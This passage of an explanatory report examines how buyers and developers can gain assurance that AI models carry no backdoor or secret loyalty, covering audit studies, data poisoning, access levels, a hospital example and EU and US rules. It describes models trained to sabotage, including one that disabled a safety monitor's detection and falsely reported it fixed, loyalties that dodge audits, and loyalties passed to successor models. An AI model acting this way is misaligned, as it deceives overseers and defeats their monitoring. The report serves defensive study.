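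Models already do some of this work. According to Roesner and Kohno, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has written much of the code for its own later versions, though people review that code. But no published experiment seems to show a model secretly passing a loyalty to its successor through a realistic training pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but may soon develop them. Subliminal learning is unlikely to pass a loyalty to a successor trained from scratch, because the successor would not share the older model's starting weights.

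A loyalty might not last for many generations, because training passes on behavior imperfectly, whereas a compiler copies its hidden code exactly. If each generation had an 80 percent chance of acquiring the loyalty, it would last for five generations only about a third of the time. It would also have to survive any later training by the developer. However, a capable model could test whether its successor was loyal and try again if it was not, which Thompson's compiler could not do.

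Monitoring is another obstacle for a secretly loyal model, because any filter it changes or loaded example it writes stays in the company's records. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says that strong monitoring could limit such a model to subtle, low-stakes actions, but that an attacker with access to training could also compromise the monitor. Auditors at least have a well-defined question to answer, which is whether the model gives one person or organization special influence over its actions. But they may struggle to distinguish loyalty from ordinary knowledge about that person or organization, and a model may behave well because it recognizes the test.

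A developer could also apply Wheeler's idea by having another company's model write or review part of the pipeline. A single attacker is unlikely to have planted the same loyalty in every company's models, so the outside model would probably not help the attack. This works best while several companies have models of similar ability, because a much weaker outside model might miss a subtle change in a leading company's work.

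The developer would have to repeat the check for every generation. Wheeler warns of a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds malicious code to one version of a compiler's source and removes it from the next. The source of the versions before and after looks clean, but the infected version has already compiled its successor. A model that helped train the next one and was then retired could pass on a hidden behavior in the same way, and testing only the models that helped train the current one would miss it. A tester can remove the malicious code from a compiler by rebuilding it from clean source with an independent compiler. A model developer would have to retrain without any data, grades or code that the suspect model had influenced, and would need records complete enough to identify them.

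## How much assurance a buyer or developer can obtain

No single check can establish that a model has no hidden behavior, so a buyer has to combine several partial checks and decide whether together they are sufficient for the model's intended use. Safety engineers record such decisions in an assurance case, which states a claim, the evidence for it and the remaining doubts. The claim might be that a file is the one its developer released. A valid signature is evidence for this, but a thief may have signed the file from a stolen account.

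Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a base model to summarize patient records before appointments. A backdoor could make the model leave an allergy out of a summary. If the model had internet access, a backdoor could also make it send the records to a stranger.

The hospital can learn a lot about its own fine-tuning if it does the work on its own machines. It can sign its data and settings, pay an outsider to replay every step, and have someone read all 5,000 training examples. Most of the doubt concerns the base model, and how much of that doubt the hospital can resolve depends on what that model's developer discloses.

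### Four levels of access

If the model is closed, the developer keeps the weights, and the hospital fine-tunes and queries the model over the internet. The hospital can't compute the digest of a file it never receives or replay training that happens on someone else's machines. It has to trust the developer about integrity and correspondence, unless the developer uses trusted hardware that can sign a record of which weights it ran. For benignity, the hospital can run test conversations, but 10,000 good summaries of ordinary records wouldn't reveal a behavior with a rare trigger. If the developer replaces the model, the hospital has to start testing again. The tests are cheap, but the hospital has to send patient records to another company.

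If the base model's weights are open, the hospital can check their signature in seconds or minutes. This detects a doctored copy uploaded under the developer's name, as long as the hospital confirms that the signature is the developer's. The hospital can also use scanners that need the weights, and scan the same file again when better tools appear. Scanning requires a rented graphics processor and someone who can interpret the results. A clean scan is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor if the attacker had the same scanner. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of the hospital's model can't reveal a backdoor that both contain.

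Some developers also publish their training data and code, which lets outsiders look for poisoned documents. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, having a language model read all 400 billion tokens of Open-1B's data would cost about $40,000. If the model wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, people would have to sort through about 332,000 false alarms to find perhaps 250 poisoned documents. Reading a random sample of 100 documents would cost much less, but the sample would have only about a 1 in 13,000 chance of including one of the 250.

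Publishing the data and code doesn't prove that they produced the weights, because a developer who trained on an undeclared dataset could blame the hardware if a rerun produced different weights.

That excuse doesn't apply to a fully auditable run. Replaying all of Open-1B's training would cost over $90,000, assuming $3 per H100 hour. Few hospitals would pay that, but 30 of them could share the work for about $3,000 each. A complete match would show that nobody had edited the weights or used undeclared data, provided the replay software was sound.

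| Access to the base | Integrity | Correspondence | Benignity | Attackers who remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Developer's word | Developer's word | Test conversations | The developer, its insiders and anyone who poisons its data |
| Open weights | Signature and digest | Developer's word | Tests and scans of the weights | The same |
| Open data and recipe | Signature and digest | Partial, because reruns don't match exactly | Tests, scans and searches of the stated data | Developers or insiders who falsify the account, and poisoners whose documents escape the search |
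| Fully auditable run | Signature and digest | Strong, if people replay the whole run | Tests, scans and searches of the actual data | Poisoners whose documents escape the search, and anyone who subverts the replay software |

At every level of access, a buyer or developer can obtain some evidence that a model is benign, but not proof. More access mainly reduces the number of people who could have planted a hidden behavior, and even at the highest level, those people include anyone who can post text on the web.

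### What an AI company can do from the inside

A developer can examine its own data, weights and training system, but it also has to worry about employees and intruders with access to them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the group calls a rough research note, considers how a developer could stop anyone from poisoning its models. Forethought is most concerned about attacks that give a model a secret loyalty, either always active or switched on by a password. It is less worried about a simpler attack, which plants a password that only removes the model's safety guardrails, but thinks this may be much harder to prevent.

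Under Forethought's Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt, audits the finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. These measures roughly support the integrity, benignity and correspondence claims. Plan B drops the training-data record. Plan C includes only the audits.

Forethought suspects that leading AI companies are currently in the position of Plan C, where an attacker could fine-tune a disloyal copy that no auditor had seen and replace the audited model with it. Better audits wouldn't prevent this, because the auditors would be examining the wrong file. Forethought expects that audits and protection against swapping will eventually be insufficient too, and it prefers Plan A.

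Forethought also thinks companies will more likely than not track all their data by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, since capable AI could do much of the engineering. This forecast assumes companies will choose to put effort into record keeping. Even with tracking, an attacker might practice against the company's data filter, or use a half-trained model to create innocent-looking data that carries a hidden loyalty. Forethought suggests keeping details of the filter from most employees and vetting any data generated midway through training.

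### How much an audit can reveal

Forethought wrote in January 2026 that audits using only a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. Later that month, Anthropic published some of the best evidence for trusting audits, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results.

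The researcher identified all five correctly, which coin flips would do about 3 percent of the time. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor. It made the monitor's detection functions return empty results, then reported that the service was fixed. The agent's overall scores and report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but it lost this evidence when it averaged and summarized thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

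However, Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger tested a less conspicuous behavior in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage harmful acts that favored a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician. The models did so in about 70 percent of conversations that met this condition and at most 2.5 percent of similar ones in which the user lacked those views.

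Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting a model to reveal the loyalty, with 30 answers from each. None worked on any model unless the auditor knew whom the model favored. Knowing what kind of user triggered the loyalty wasn't enough. An automated agent also failed to elicit the behavior when it wasn't told the name. It used the same auditing tool as Anthropic's agent, Petri, but ran only 20 audits for each model and level of knowledge. A larger search might have done better, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. They do suggest that an auditor's success in catching an open saboteur is a poor guide to whether it can detect a narrow loyalty.

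Auditors could try likely names one at a time. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority people whom a model might secretly serve, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes all the insiders at leading companies. When Lamerton and Roger asked their three main models directly about the right politician, three to five of 30 answers exposed the loyalty. At a rate of one in ten, 30 questions would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it, and covering 25 names would take 750 questions. But when the researchers diluted the poisoned examples with a larger number of ordinary conversations, at most one answer in 30 exposed the loyalty. A hospital would also need a different list, perhaps of drug and device makers.

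Checking the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated samples of 100 conversations from each training set for anything concerning, and it identified poisoned examples even when they made up about 3 percent of the data, although with more false alarms. This result supports Forethought's preference for tracking data. The check is also practical for the hospital, which could have a model read all 5,000 of its examples. The result is much weaker support for searching a web crawl, where poisoned documents could be one in a million.

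### What to do about the remaining doubt

The hospital could choose an auditable base model, but it would be weaker. Open-1B's benchmark average was 6.5 points below that of a similar-sized open model, and the hospital's 7-billion-weight alternative would probably be further ahead. Suppose the weaker model missed an allergy in 2 percent of summaries and the stronger one in 1 percent. At 200 summaries a day for patients with allergies, the hospital would accept two extra errors a day to guard against a backdoor that may not exist. This would be a bad trade for most hospitals at present, though that could change if auditable models improve.

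If the hospital trained its own base model, it would not have to trust another developer. Training Open-1B took about 34,000 hours of H100 time, or roughly $100,000 at the same assumed price, and standard software would have needed at most a fifth of that. These figures exclude salaries and failed attempts, and the model has only 1.6 billion weights. The hospital would still need web text that strangers could have poisoned, and it would have to trust its own engineers with the weights. The Coalition for Secure AI calls it a dangerous assumption that internally developed models are inherently secure.

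Cleaning the model as a precaution is much cheaper. Extra training on varied, clean examples often weakens a carelessly made backdoor, so it may be worth doing if the summaries stay as good. Forethought also proposes training a model to behave badly in response to several passwords, then teaching it that a master password overrides them all. The company would put the master password in every prompt and hope that it also overrode an attacker's. Nobody knows whether this would work on an unknown password. Cleaning isn't evidence that the model is benign, because the hospital can't tell whether it removed anything.

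The most dependable response is to limit what the model can do. A summarizer doesn't need to run commands, open web pages or read the records of patients who have no appointment. If the hospital runs it on a machine without a network connection and displays its output as plain text, a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's can't send anything to an attacker, whatever the weights contain. These limits are easy to check because ordinary software enforces them. A closed model can't run on the hospital's isolated machine, so open weights have an advantage here even if nobody inspects them.

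The model could still write a false summary. According to a footnote in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a company can trust a model with a password-triggered loyalty as long as the password is absent. In a hospital, an attacker might put the trigger in a referral letter, or the trigger could appear by accident if it is an ordinary phrase or date. Doctors could compare each summary with the record, but at two minutes each, 200 summaries a day would take nearly seven hours of staff time.

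A cheaper safeguard is to have an unrelated model list the allergies and medicines in each record, then have a simple program check that the summary includes them. Lists are much easier to compare than two differently worded summaries. This check covers only the facts on the list, so doctors would still need to see the original record before making a serious decision.

### What the law and official guidance require

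The European Commission's text of *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures, "where appropriate", against attacks on training data and on "pre-trained components used in training". A backdoored base model is such a component. The rule therefore covers whether a base model is benign as well as what records exist for it, but it contains no test that a maker could pass to show that the model is clean.

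The rule also doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm CMS says the rule will now apply from December 2, 2027, to standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028, to those in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards as one reason for the changes. The scope of one draft standard, as listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, repeats Article 15's wording on poisoning almost exactly.

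The hospital's summarizer might not be high-risk. According to the Omnibus, software meant only for user assistance or efficiency has no safety function, and a tool that saves doctors reading time could fit that description. It could still be high-risk for another reason, such as if it counts as a medical device in its own right.

Separate rules cover the developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must publish a summary of their training content and tell companies that build on the model where the data came from and how it was curated. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, must also carry out adversarial testing and protect the model from attack. Adversarial testing comes closer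 than these records to showing that a model is benign, though it cannot exclude a hidden trigger.

Developers of free, open-source models below the systemic-risk level may be exempt from giving documentation to downstream users, but they still have to publish the summary. A hospital that downloads a small open model may therefore be entitled to less information than one that pays for a closed model.

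People who modify a general-purpose model usually have no duties under these rules. According to the European Commission, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation, and even then they must document only their own changes. For a base model trained on 10 trillion tokens, this means training on roughly 3.3 trillion more. The hospital's 5,000 examples might contain 10 million tokens, about 1/330,000 of that amount. The threshold spares small organizations a lot of paperwork, but it has little to do with the risk of a backdoor. ProjectDiscovery's planted command took two and a half hours of training on one processor, and a Lazarus-style edit takes no training.

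In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice for federal agencies. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that agencies should ask whether they can see a model's training data and process. If they can't, CISA recommends treating the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and managing its risks more strictly, even if it has an open-source license. As reported, the advice depends on what a developer discloses, not its nationality, so it would apply equally to Chinese and American open-weight models. Its intended readers would include a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not a private hospital.

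CISA focuses its advice on records and recommends extra caution when they are missing. In an earlier post, *Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, CISA says that if a developer trains a model in a publicly verifiable way or on public data, other people can study it and gain confidence that it has no backdoors. This falls short of proof because a verifiable run makes the right data available for inspection but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a poisoned page.

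Cybersecurity agencies from eight countries, including the US National Security Agency, issued joint guidance in March 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* lists the participants. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the guidance warns of model poisoning and hidden backdoors. For external data, the guidance recommends hashes, signatures and lineage tracking, as well as quarantine and testing before use. Testing can help show whether the data is harmless, while the other measures produce records.

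Industry guidance has a similar emphasis. Google's security adviser Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, recommends recording where a model came from, who trained it and which data and code they used, partly because nobody can review its weights by hand. The Coalition for Secure AI goes further, advising companies not to deploy models without proper provenance. Applied strictly, this advice would rule out most models on Hugging Face. The coalition also tells companies that adopt outside AI applications to confirm through testing that they contain no backdoor, but it names no test that could do so.
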